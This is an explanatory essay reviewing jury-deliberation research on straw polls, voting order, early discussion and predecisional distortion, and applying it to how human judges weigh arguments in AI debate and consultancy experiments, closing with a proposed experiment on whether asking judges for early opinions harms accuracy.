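Devine and colleagues also found that juries that reviewed the evidence more thoroughly tended to convict less often, even after allowing for the strength of the evidence. Of their findings, this comes closest to linking careful deliberation with the verdict, but we can't tell whether the extra acquittals were correct. A thorough review may have exposed weaknesses in the prosecution's case, or a stubborn minority in favour of acquittal may have made the jury keep going back over the evidence. The second explanation has some support, because acquittals were also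 strongly related to whether a leader emerged among the jurors who wanted to acquit.

Jurors seem to prefer good deliberation. In *Do Juries Deliberate?*, Gastil, Burkhalter and Black (2007) analysed accounts from 267 jurors who had served on criminal juries in municipal courts, and found that those who described better deliberation were also more satisfied. Their measure covered the overall quality of deliberation, so the finding doesn't show that jurors prefer to start from the evidence. Jurors who were pleased with the verdict may also have remembered the discussion more fondly.

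### Did the style cause the difference?

A verdict-first jury can look hasty and an evidence-first jury thorough even if the way they started had no effect on either. If eleven of the twelve jurors think the answer is obvious, somebody might suggest a vote and the jury might finish in twenty minutes. If most of the jurors are confused, they might want to go through the testimony before committing themselves.

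Hastie and Ellsworth avoided part of this problem by showing every jury the same film, so the evidence-first juries can't have had harder cases. But those juries could still have had different kinds of jurors. In Ellsworth's experiment, the court judge in the film warned the jurors not to become too committed to a position, and a few of them took this to mean that they shouldn't begin with a vote, even though the experimenter had told them that most juries do. Jurors who followed the warning that closely may have been more careful in general, and might have discussed the evidence thoroughly even if they had voted first.

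The initial balance of opinion matters too. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, used a survey of nearly 3,500 jurors in serious criminal cases from four large American courts. Juries with a substantial majority for conviction on the first vote convicted 89% of the time, and those with a substantial majority for acquittal acquitted 87% of the time. Closely divided juries were more likely to hang. If closely divided juries also tend to prefer one style of deliberation, that style will appear to cause longer deliberations and more hung juries. A fair comparison would need juries that started with the same split.

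In the same survey, more than half of the jurors said they began to lean towards one side while hearing the evidence, and only about 20% said they first did so during deliberation. Still, 24% changed their minds during deliberation, so it can make a difference even for jurors who already have an opinion.

Hastie and his co-authors assigned the voting rule at random, but the rule was associated with how long juries talked, how much small minorities spoke and how quickly large factions grew, as well as with deliberation style. Any of these could explain a difference in the verdicts.

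The obvious solution is to tell some juries to vote first and others to wait, but none of the jury studies described above did this. *Jury Decision Making* cites work by Kameda from 1991 as a sign that deliberation style can influence how juries deliberate, but it still lists style among the possible effects that need more research before anyone can draw firm conclusions. The reviewers thought that evidence-first deliberation might help a minority, because jurors who share an unpopular view would have time to find each other before facing pressure from the majority. This is plausible, but a judge who sits alone wouldn't benefit.

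Even if starting from the evidence makes juries more thorough, it may not make them more accurate. A jury can get the facts right and still match them to the wrong verdict. Ellsworth found that her juries generally corrected factual errors as they talked, and none was still wrong about an important fact at the end of the hour. But only about half of their statements about the law were correct. When a jury changed its position on a legal point, it replaced a wrong statement with a right one 52% of the time and a right statement with a wrong one 48% of the time. After deliberating, jurors understood the court judge's instructions no better than people who had watched the film and answered the questionnaire without deliberating.

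Discussing the evidence more would not have helped these juries with their main weakness. A judge of an AI debate could make a similar mistake by following every argument about the facts but misunderstanding the question.

### The case for starting with a vote

Voting first can save a great deal of time, because the twelve jurors learn whether they already agree and, if they don't, which verdicts still have support. If nobody wants to convict Johnson of first-degree murder, they can spend less time on whether he planned the killing and more on whether he acted in self-defence. The evidence-first juries in Ellsworth's experiment brought up more facts, but not every extra fact was worth discussing. Some juries spent time on Johnson's health and his family.

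Starting with a vote may also improve the discussion by giving jurors someone to argue against. Saltzburg had expected juries that didn't need unanimity to be about as accurate on the facts as unanimous ones, partly because opposing factions might bring out the evidence by arguing over it. Irving and colleagues gave much the same reason for AI debate, where two opposing advocates might help a judge find the truth.

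The risk comes from jurors being both advocates and judges. A juror who has publicly argued for manslaughter must later decide whether to abandon it, whereas a debater arguing for Bali doesn't have to decide whether Bali is the right answer. Hastie and his co-authors suspected that jurors who vote early feel bound by what they have said and spend their time defending it. Experiments on the timing and order of polls test part of this suspicion more directly, while research on predecisional distortion examines whether an opinion can bias someone who has never stated it to a group.

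These advantages are also smaller for a single judge. There are no other jurors whose positions a vote could reveal, and the two debaters in an AI debate have usually already identified what they disagree about. An early verdict could still save the judge time, but only if they leave some of the debate unread.

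## Does an early straw poll change a jury's verdict?

An early straw poll can change how individual jurors vote, especially when they vote aloud one after another. There is much less evidence that it often changes the verdict. The idea that the first vote decides the case comes mainly from a separate finding that the side with a majority on the first ballot nearly always wins. The majority could win that often even if the ballot had no effect.

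### The first-ballot majority usually wins

Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, reported this finding in *The American Jury* (1966). Their project had recorded several real deliberations in 1955, and the resulting protests led the federal government and most states to close the jury room to researchers. Kalven and Zeisel instead interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed how each jury had first voted:

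| Guilty votes on the first ballot | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | Failed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1–5 | 41 | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7–11 | 105 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 12 | 43 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first-ballot majority got its verdict more than 90% of the time, and *Jury Decision Making* calls this one of the most robust results in the field. But 69 of the 225 juries were already unanimous on the first ballot. Without those juries and the ten that split evenly, the majority got its verdict about 87% of the time.

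The pattern also depends on an initial majority. In the Frank Johnson experiment, most juries chose a verdict that only a minority of jurors had favoured beforehand.

Majorities for acquittal seem somewhat more likely to prevail than majorities for conviction, though the larger survey by Waters and Hans shows no such difference. In Kalven and Zeisel's figures, a minority that wanted to acquit won over the rest in 5% of juries (only about five juries), and a minority that wanted to convict did so in 2% (about one jury).

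*Jury Decision Making* describes a mock-jury experiment in which two-thirds majorities prevailed much more often when they favored acquittal than when they favored conviction. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric Influence in Mock Jury Deliberation*, traced the difference to the standard of proof. It appeared when they told jurors to convict only if guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, and disappeared when guilt only had to be more likely than not. This makes sense because under the stricter standard, a juror who wants to acquit only has to raise a doubt. The judge of an AI debate usually picks the more probable answer, so there is no reason to expect either debater to have a similar advantage.

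### Why this doesn't show that the ballot matters

An early straw poll could predict a jury's verdict without affecting it. If nine of the twelve jurors enter the jury room convinced that the defendant is guilty, the jury will probably convict whether or not it takes a poll. The nine can offer more arguments than the other three, and the evidence that persuaded them may well persuade the rest.

Some first ballots also come too late to show what jurors thought at the outset. Kalven and Zeisel assumed that jurors voted for the verdict they had favoured when they entered the room. Later interviews with jurors from serious criminal trials confirmed that the first ballot predicts the verdict well, but also suggested that jurors influence one another before they vote. If a jury votes 10–2 after an hour of discussion, for example, most of the persuading may already have happened. AOM Insights' *The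 Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* cites a finding that two-thirds of juries take an unofficial vote within the first half-hour. The rest talk for longer first or never take one.

The figures also depend on jurors' memories. Jurors already know the verdict when researchers interview them, and they may remember the first vote as closer to the verdict than it was.

To measure a poll's effects, researchers need to compare juries that start with the same mix of opinions but vote in different ways or at different times. They also need to separate three effects. A poll shows jurors what the others think, commits each juror to a position in front of the group, and influences what the jury discusses next. These effects can occur separately. For example, a secret ballot gives jurors the count without committing anyone publicly, and a poll at the end of deliberation has little discussion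 left to influence.

### Hearing how others voted

Jurors can have a good reason to change their minds when they hear other people's votes. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely to begin with, and that each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right. One juror leans towards acquittal, but then hears three others vote guilty. Each guilty vote multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/40, or 1.5, and the juror's own opinion divides them by 1.5:

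odds of guilt = 1.5³ / 1.5 = 2.25

This is a probability of about 69%. The juror should now think the defendant is probably guilty, although 69% falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

This only works if the three votes are independent. If two of the voters copied the first, their votes add no information, the odds are 1.5/1.5, and the juror should be at 50%. A juror who hears three people say "guilty" in turn can't easily tell whether the later voters copied the first.

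People seem to learn from earlier votes. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared groups that voted in sequence with groups that voted all at once, and found that those who voted in sequence used what they could infer from the votes before theirs.

In theory, jurors who vote all at once could make a similar inference. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else also votes to convict, so a perfectly strategic juror would assume that they will and treat this as evidence of guilt. If everyone reasoned this way, requiring unanimity could make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. But participants in the experiment didn't reliably do this, and they drew inferences more readily from votes they had heard than from votes they had to imagine.

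According to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, experiments have shown that groups choose better when members can revise their votes after seeing the independent votes of others. The paper argues that seeing others' votes does harm if members haven't first voted independently. On this view, a jury should collect everyone's opinion before revealing any of them. When jurors vote in turn around the table, as some of Ellsworth's juries did, only the first one votes without having heard anyone else.

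### A jury split three to three

The order of voting should matter most when a jury is evenly divided. Suppose three of six jurors privately think the defendant is guilty and three think he isn't. The foreperson asks them to vote aloud, and by chance the three who favour conviction are sitting together and go first.

The first juror votes guilty before hearing any other votes. The second and third already think the defendant is guilty, so the votes they hear give them no reason to change their minds. The fourth thinks the defendant is not guilty, but has heard three guilty votes and no support for that view.

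If the fourth juror votes honestly, the count becomes 3–1. The fifth juror then has an ally and will probably vote honestly too, and the poll is likely to end at 3–3. If the fourth juror gives in, the count becomes 4–0 and the fifth juror faces more pressure than the fourth did. The poll could then end at 4–2, 5–1 or even 6–0, even though the jurors were privately split evenly.

If the foreperson had started on the other side of the table, the jurors who favoured acquittal would have voted first. The fourth voter would then have been someone who favoured conviction, facing three votes of not guilty. An alternating order would have put much less pressure on anyone. The table shows what each voter hears if everyone votes honestly:

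| Voter | Heard so far, if the guilty side goes first | Heard so far, if the sides alternate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | 1 guilty | 1 guilty |
| 3 | 2 guilty | 1 guilty, 1 not guilty |
| 4 | 3 guilty | 2 guilty, 1 not guilty |
| 5 | 3 guilty, 1 not guilty | 2 guilty, 2 not guilty |
| 6 | 3 guilty, 2 not guilty | 3 guilty, 2 not guilty |

Davis, Stasson and colleagues studied evenly split six-person mock juries in *Effects of Straw Polls on Group Decision Making* (1988). Davis, Kameda and colleagues followed up in 1989 with *Some Social Mechanics of Group Decision Making*, which covered the order of polling and the distribution of opinion in the jury. The fourth voter was influenced by who had voted before, and the timing of the poll also mattered, but the estimated effect on verdicts was surprisingly small.

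One reason may be that a straw poll isn't binding. A juror who gives in during the poll can return to their original opinion when the discussion starts, and the two jurors who still hold that opinion can argue for it. The order of voting would change the verdict only if several uncertain things all happened. As an invented example, suppose that one in five fourth voters switch to guilty because they heard three guilty votes, and that a jury is 25 percentage points more likely to convict after a 4–2 poll than after a 3–3 poll. The order of voting would then raise the conviction rate by only five points.

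Evenly split juries also seem to be uncommon, as only ten of Kalven and Zeisel's 225 juries divided six to six on the first ballot. If the order of voting has only a small effect on verdicts in evenly split juries, where it should matter most, its average effect across all juries is probably smaller still. It could still decide a particular case, and a difference of five points would matter a great deal to a defendant.

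Juries could avoid the problem by voting simultaneously. For groups that prefer to vote aloud, Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, propose a way of voting that keeps the running count balanced, much like the alternating order in the table. They say it almost eliminates people publicly going along with the group while privately disagreeing. A written ballot is probably good enough for most juries, since voting order seems to change verdicts so little.

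### Voting in public

A show of hands reveals how each juror voted. Jurors in the minority might then feel exposed and join the majority, or jurors on both sides might feel that they can't back down because everyone has seen their position.

Kerr and MacCoun (1985), in *The effects of jury size and polling method*, tested this with 612 students in mock juries of three, six or twelve people. The juries deliberated on nine armed-robbery cases and voted either by secret written ballot or by a show of hands. Earlier studies had not found an effect of polling method. Kerr and MacCoun attributed this to small samples and overly one-sided cases, so they used more juries and closer cases.

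When a case was close, juries of the usual sizes were less likely to hang if they voted secretly. This suggests that people find it hard to abandon a position they have taken in front of others, and it is probably the best evidence from juries for that effect. If public voting mainly put pressure on the minority, a show of hands should lead to fewer hung juries, because the minority would give in sooner.

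However, the result concerns whether juries agree, not whether their verdicts are accurate. A secret ballot could help a juror drop a weak objection without embarrassment, but it could equally help a juror who wants to go home drop a good one. Kerr and MacCoun also compared two ways of polling with each other, so their study doesn't show how either compares with no poll.

They found that larger juries hung more often, but detected no difference in how six-person and twelve-person juries moved towards a decision. This makes it a little more reasonable to apply the results of experiments on six-person juries to full juries. Juries of three behaved differently from both, so these findings may not hold for very small groups.

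A poll can also affect jurors by showing how close the group is to a decision. In experiments on voting thresholds, people's votes depended heavily on how close the current count was to the number required. A 9–3 poll can therefore affect a jury that needs ten votes differently from one that needs twelve, even though it gives both the same information about the defendant.

Someone who judges an AI debate alone and writes down a credence is more like a juror voting by secret ballot than one voting openly, because there is no group to lose face in front of. Sometimes the debaters can see the credences, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, but they are advocates whom the judge expects to disagree with, and the judge doesn't have to reach a verdict with them as a juror does with eleven other people.

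### Losing what only one person knows

A poll might do the most damage when it produces agreement too quickly. One purpose of discussion is to pool facts that different members hold. Stasser and Titus (1985) point out that this can correct individual mistakes, because people who each have an incomplete and biased set of facts may be able to assemble an unbiased picture together.

Suppose three friends are choosing between Bali and Alaska. They all know that Bali is warm and that the food there is cheap. Each also knows one good thing about Alaska that the others don't. One has heard that the northern lights will be unusually bright, another has a cousin who will lend them a cabin, and the third has found a half-price flight. If these facts matter equally, each friend sees two reasons to choose Bali and one to choose Alaska, so each prefers Bali. Together, however, they have three reasons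 to choose Alaska and only two to choose Bali.

If they vote first, the result is 3–0 for Bali. Nobody has to defend Alaska, and the conversation may well stop there. If they first list everything they know, they will discover that Alaska is better. The poll accurately records each person's opinion, but each opinion is based on only some of the facts.

In an experiment by Stasser and Titus, four-person groups of students chose among three candidates for student president. When each member knew only some of the best candidate's strengths, the groups usually chose someone else, even though the members together had all the necessary information. Discussion often failed to correct their first impressions, so groups can make this mistake without taking a poll.

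Polling first seems to make group decisions worse. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who exchange preferences at the start pay less attention to information that not everybody has. The exchange affects what members pay attention to more than their willingness to back down. They could easily change their minds if they took in the missing facts, but they have less reason to listen for them once they know what everyone prefers.

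This is the strongest experimental argument against starting with a vote, but it is unclear how far it applies to juries. Stasser and Titus gave their participants different facts, whereas jurors all hear the same testimony. Jurors do notice and remember different things, and some know things from their own lives, such as whether people often carry a knife when fishing. But a juror who has forgotten a piece of evidence can still recognise it when someone else mentions it. Several people judging one AI debate are in the same position as jurors, since they all read the same transcript.

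The effect probably also depends on the result of the poll, because a divided vote can start a discussion that a unanimous vote would have ended. If the three friends had voted two to one, the one who preferred Alaska would have had to explain why, and the cabin or the flight would probably have come up.

In Kalven and Zeisel's study, all 69 juries that were unanimous on the first ballot returned the verdict they had voted for. Most of those cases were probably easy. But if early votes ever prevent a jury from finding a good argument, it would most likely happen in juries like these, and comparing the first ballot with the verdict would not reveal it.

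### Talking before all the evidence is in

Courts have long worried about jurors making up their minds even before a straw poll at the start of deliberation. Jurors hear one side's case first, and they might decide too soon if they discuss it before hearing the other side. Courts therefore traditionally tell jurors not to discuss the case with anyone, including each other, until the trial is over.

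In 1995, Arizona relaxed this rule for civil trials, in which one party (the plaintiff) sues another. Jurors may now discuss the evidence during breaks, as long as they are all present in the jury room and reserve judgement about who should win. A committee of court judges, lawyers and former jurors had proposed the change. It argued that jurors would understand the evidence better if they could ask each other questions while it was fresh, and that the group could test a juror's tentative conclusions. For example, a juror who misunderstands an early witness may misread later evidence, and a discussion during a break could correct the mistake. Critics worried that jurors who shared tentative conclusions would settle on a verdict too early.

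The state also allowed researchers to test the reform on real trials. In *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials* (2003), Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues compared juries that were allowed to discuss the evidence before deliberations with juries that were not. They had permission to videotape 50 civil trials, including the jurors' conversations during breaks and their final deliberations. An earlier study of the reform had relied on post-trial questionnaires for jurors. The recordings let Diamond and colleagues look directly for the problem critics feared, by checking whether jurors announced verdicts early and whether those who did later voted the same way. They acknowledge that 50 trials is a small sample for comparing verdicts.

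Field studies of such reforms have generally found no systematic effect on verdicts. However, a later experiment shows how discussion could change many verdicts without changing the share of cases each side wins.

Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung ran this experiment with mock juries in a civil case. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises their 2018 article. Some juries had a brief discussion between the plaintiff's case and the defendant's, while the others had to wait until the end. Kerr and Jung kept the two sides' cases about equally strong overall, but varied whether the strong evidence came early or late and which side it favoured, to distinguish a preference for early evidence from a preference for the plaintiff.

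The proportion of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could discuss the case early and juries that couldn't. Early discussion helped whichever side benefited more from the evidence that came after it, rather than consistently favouring the plaintiff as critics had expected. In their final deliberations, juries that had discussed the case early gave more weight to the later evidence and less to what they had heard before the discussion.

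Kerr and Jung suggest that jurors considered the early evidence covered because they had already discussed it, so they spent the final deliberation on what was new. The first discussion may also have made them more confident that they had understood the early evidence, which gave them less reason to return to it.

This would explain why the field studies found no effect. Suppose early discussion makes the side with the stronger late evidence ten percentage points more likely to win. If that side is the plaintiff in half the trials and the defendant in the other half, the gains and losses cancel out and plaintiffs win as often as before. A researcher who counted only plaintiffs' victories would conclude that discussion was harmless, even though some people would have lost cases they should have won.

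This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest theory of early commitment. If jurors had formed an opinion during the first discussion and then defended it against later evidence, the early evidence should have counted for more, but in this experiment it counted for less. The early discussion seems to have biased jurors by making them neglect the evidence they had already discussed. A warning to keep an open mind wouldn't help much, because these jurors were, if anything, too open to later evidence. They would have needed to review the early evidence at the end.

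Kerr and Jung suggest that regular and frequent discussions might reduce the bias, or that court judges could warn jurors about it. But they doubt such warnings work and think it safest to keep the traditional ban. The size of the effect may also depend on the details of their experiment. A single discussion very near the start or end of a trial should matter less, because nearly all the evidence would come after or before it. The effect might also vary with the length of the discussion and with whether one side's case is clearly stronger.

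These results don't rule out jurors committing themselves early. Kerr and Jung's jurors discussed the evidence halfway through but didn't have to vote on it, and a juror who has told eleven people that the plaintiff should win may react to the defendant's case differently from one who has only talked about the witnesses. Kerr and MacCoun's result suggests that publicly taking a side makes people harder to persuade. So a discussion halfway through a trial could make jurors neglect the early evidence, while a public vote at the same point could make them cling to it.

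## Does an early opinion commit a single human judge?

An early opinion can commit a lone judge only through the judge's own thinking. Merely leaning towards Bali might make the judge read Alice's next speech less generously, and writing down "70% Bali" might make the judge reluctant to change that number. Researchers can avoid only the second effect, by not asking for early credences, because they can't stop judges from forming opinions.

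Psychologists have good evidence that people's leanings bias their judgment, and some evidence, from tasks much simpler than judging a debate, that stating an opinion makes people less responsive to later information. In experiments on AI debates, human judges often changed an opinion they had already stated. But those experiments asked every judge for an early opinion, so they can't show whether asking did any harm.

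### Leaning towards one side

Psychologists call the first effect predecisional distortion. People read new evidence as more favourable than it is to the side they currently lean towards. The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes how Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo of Cornell University tested this with mock trials. They gave 126 students a civil case to read and 122 a criminal one. The students first watched a video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which warned them against hasty conclusions. As they then read the case background and witness statements, they marked which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win. Finally, they gave a verdict without looking back. Carlson and Russo repeated the experiment with 148 people from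 the jury pool of a Wisconsin courthouse.

Some distortion towards the leading verdict appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. These percentages are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, since about half of the participants might have erred in the leader's favour by chance if their ratings were just noisy. Noise doesn't as easily explain why people distorted the evidence more when they were more confident. The distortion was also about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students. Carlson and Russo thought that these older participants arrived with firmer beliefs and so became confident sooner. The video's warning didn't prevent the bias, and because every participant saw the warning, we can't tell whether it helped a little.

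An invented example shows how this could affect a verdict. Suppose a judge starts with 50% credence in Alaska and hears three equally strong arguments, one for Alaska and then two for Bali. Each argument should double the odds of the side it supports, so the odds of Alaska should go from 1 to 2, back to 1, and then to 1/2, which is a credence of 33%.

Now suppose that the judge lets any argument against the current leader multiply the odds by only 1.5. Alaska takes the lead with the first argument and still has it after the second, so both arguments for Bali get the reduced weight:

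odds of Alaska = 2 / (1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 0.89

This is a credence of 47%. The judge still picks Bali, but only just. If opposing arguments multiplied the odds by less than about 1.41, the judge would pick Alaska. The order of the arguments now matters too:

| Order of the arguments | Credence in Alaska without distortion | Credence in Alaska with distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, Bali, Bali | 33% | 47% |
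| Bali, Alaska, Bali | 33% | 27% |
| Bali, Bali, Alaska | 33% | 27% |

Order can have real effects at least this large. In *Predecisional Information Distortion*, DeKay (2015) reviewed experiments that steered people towards one option by changing what they read first. This typically moved the share who chose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, even though everyone eventually saw the same information. Paying people for accuracy didn't remove the bias. People even distorted facts that couldn't favour either side, such as identical descriptions of two apartments' interiors.

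Physicians were a partial exception. In one study, later information influenced them more than earlier information, and in another the order made no difference. DeKay suggests this may be because the physicians answered one question after the first three items, but two or three questions about each of the three later items, which pointed the other way. If he is right, asking about a piece of evidence can give it more weight. A judge who reports a credence after every speech might then weigh the speeches more evenly than a judge who is never asked for one.

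An AI debate also has a safeguard that Carlson and Russo's experiment lacked, because Bob can repeat a neglected argument and explain why it matters. Participants in the experiment read alone, and nobody pointed out when they had dismissed strong evidence. Bob's reminder may not be enough, since a judge who favours Alaska could discount it too.

### Putting an opinion on record

Predecisional distortion seems to need only a private leaning. Carlson and Russo thought it arose because people want their beliefs to fit together, and someone who had said nothing would want that too. But their participants recorded a leaning as they went through the evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having an opinion from the effect of stating it. DeKay describes another method, in which people rate the evidence before, during and after a decision, and their ratings drift towards supporting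 whatever they eventually choose. They don't have to update a stated preference after every item, which suggests that the bias isn't just a product of constant polling.

Stating an opinion may still add to the problem. *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman et al., 2015) found that making a choice left people less sensitive to later information. In one experiment, participants estimated the average of a series of numbers, and choosing partway through made their estimates worse. In another, they judged simple perceptual evidence, and choosing made them less likely to revise their decisions.

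Their modelling suggests that making a choice reduces the weight of all later evidence, whichever side it supports. In the example above, only arguments against the leader lost weight. Suppose instead that a judge picks Alaska after one argument for it, and every later argument then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2. Two arguments for Bali would again leave Alaska at 47%, but a second argument for Alaska would raise the judge's credence in it to only 75%, instead of 80%.

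In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, participants received two streams of evidence and gave an estimate at the end. After the first stream, they made a choice on some trials and a response that involved no choice on the others. The second stream had less influence on the final estimate when participants had made a choice, whether the evidence was numerical or perceptual.

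Repeated questions may have a similar effect. Yearsley and Pothos (2016), in *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, found that people changed their opinions more slowly when they had to keep making judgements. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* likewise reports that people revised their beliefs less when asked for judgements along the way. This wouldn't happen to the ideal judge in Kovařík and Carey's model. Both papers explain the result with a model from quantum theory, in which each judgement resets a person's state of mind to match the answer just given. The result could be right even if this model is wrong, because people may simply prefer to stay close to their last answer.

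These experiments provide the best evidence that an early poll can itself make a single person less responsive, because they compare asking with not asking. It is unclear how well they apply to AI debates. Averaging a series of numbers is very different from following an argument, and no opposing debater pointed out what participants had missed. The experiments on choices also made participants pick a side, whereas a judge who reports a credence can move from 70% to 55% without admitting to a mistake. If the harm comes from picking a side, credences should be safer than provisional verdicts, but none of these experiments tested this in a debate.

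### Judges who start undecided

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges reported a credence before the debate and again after every round. At the first report, they had read only the question and the two possible answers. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge hadn't. They wrote up to 750 characters per speech, including up to 250 of verified quotations. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions before deciding whether to continue.

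Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between humans and in 74% of the 96 consultancies with a human consultant. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and the quotations revealed only 3.5% of the story. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy partway through the experiment, when the mix of participants had changed, but the difference remained just significant after they allowed for who was judging. When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate showed no advantage.

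Reporting a credence after every round evidently didn't stop judges from doing well. But this is weak evidence about whether an early opinion would have committed them to it, because nearly all of them began without one. Prior credences were between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%, as expected when judges know nothing about the story in question. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test judges with strong prior views.

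A judge could still have formed an opinion in the first round and then clung to it. The best clues come from the debates that judges got wrong. In 25% of these, the judge stopped after a single round, and in another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching to a different answer. Michael and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a total of 24 mistaken verdicts, so these would be about six debates and two debates, respectively.

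Judges who stop after one round may be deciding too soon. The two late switches look like the opposite problem, since those judges abandoned an earlier opinion and then gave nobody a chance to challenge the new one. We can't tell how risky stopping early is without knowing how many *correct* verdicts came after one round. Judges probably stop sooner when a question looks easy, so many of those quick verdicts may have been right.

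Other mistakes were more common. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 46% the honest debater failed to use important evidence. (One debate could have several problems.) A judge might miss a clear argument because of a bias towards the other side or because of careless reading.

Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the first round and whenever the judge's preferred answer changes. They didn't test this, but it seems sensible whether the judge is too stubborn or too easily swayed, because the losing side gets to reply to the reasoning behind the verdict. The rule would need a maximum number of rounds, since a judge who changed sides every time could otherwise never stop.

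It would be most useful for judges who feel certain, who also have the least reason to ask for another round. In the human debates, judges were right more often than their confidence implied when it was below 90%, but they were overconfident above that. Judges who ended a debate at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

### Judges who start with an answer

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. For each claim, the judges first said whether it was true and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which GPT-4o played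 both debaters or the consultant, and could ask questions before giving a final answer and confidence rating.

Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, accuracy changed as follows:

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

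Debate helped sceptics and judges with mainstream views by about the same amount. Its advantage over consultancy was clear for judges with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

The consultancies provide the strongest evidence that recording an answer doesn't commit a judge to it. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge changed sides in about 60% of sessions. This was often a mistake, since about half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

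In debates, judges changed their answers only about a quarter of the time, and more than 60% of those changes were corrections. This is roughly what we would want from an opponent, who gives judges reasons both to keep a correct answer and to abandon a wrong one.

Confident judges were harder to correct. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. A perfectly rational judge would show the same pattern, so it alone does not establish that an early opinion commits a judge. Someone who is 60% sure of Alaska needs evidence favoring Bali by 1.5 to 1 to become evenly split, while someone who is 90% sure needs 9 to 1. To show that confident judges are biased, researchers would have to show that they move less than the evidence warrants, and for most arguments nobody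 knows how far a judge should move.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aviation or only supported exploratory research. People who think supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement. They recruited participants so that about half began with a false general belief of this kind.

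Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. They chose a statement and rated their confidence, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose and rated again. These judges worked alone, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is statistically significant but probably overstates the benefit of debate. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would mean a net gain of 15 correct answers. The debate group started about ten points below the consultancy group, and a group whose first score is low by chance will often do better the second time anyway. The two groups' final scores differ by only about nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size.

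Carro and colleagues also checked whether less confident judges benefited more, pooling these judges with others who later deliberated in groups. Judges with low initial confidence improved by about four percentage points more than those with high confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at any cutoff they tried between low and high. It is in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues' results and has the same alternative explanation.

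Another of Carro and colleagues' conditions comes closer to separating judges' opinions from the answers they had put on record. After the debate, these judges answered a new question on the same topic, so they had no earlier answer to take back. For example, after reading a debate about US policy, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

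If a recorded answer held judges back, we might expect this group to do better. It ended at 58.4%, almost the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered their original question again. But the true difference could be as much as 15 percentage points in favour of the new question or 13 points against it, so the result doesn't rule out an important effect. The debate also hadn't addressed the new question directly, which may have made it harder and hidden any benefit from starting fresh.

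### The missing comparison

These three experiments show that people can change their minds after stating an opinion, and that a debate can help them change them for the better. They don't show how the judges would have decided if nobody had asked for an early opinion. If 70% of judges who state an early opinion reach the right verdict, the figure might be 65% or 75% if they hadn't stated one.

Asking judges for their answer before a debate helps to show whether the debate led them to the right answer or they already knew it. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. used a separate condition to measure how well judges did without a debate. Carro et al. chose to ask the same people before and after. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but it also means that every judge has committed to an answer before the debate starts.

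To test whether asking for an early opinion does harm, researchers could randomly assign judges to groups that see the same debates. One group would give only a final verdict, another would also give a prior credence, and a third would give running credences as well. Judges in the first group should do another task when the others give their credences, such as copying out a sentence from the last speech, because a pause might help by itself. Another group could pick a side instead of giving a credence, to test whether picking a side is what makes people less responsive.

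Researchers would need about 1,100 judges in each group, if each judged one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 290 in each group. An experiment the size of Michael and colleagues' could therefore miss a fall in accuracy that would matter over thousands of training debates.

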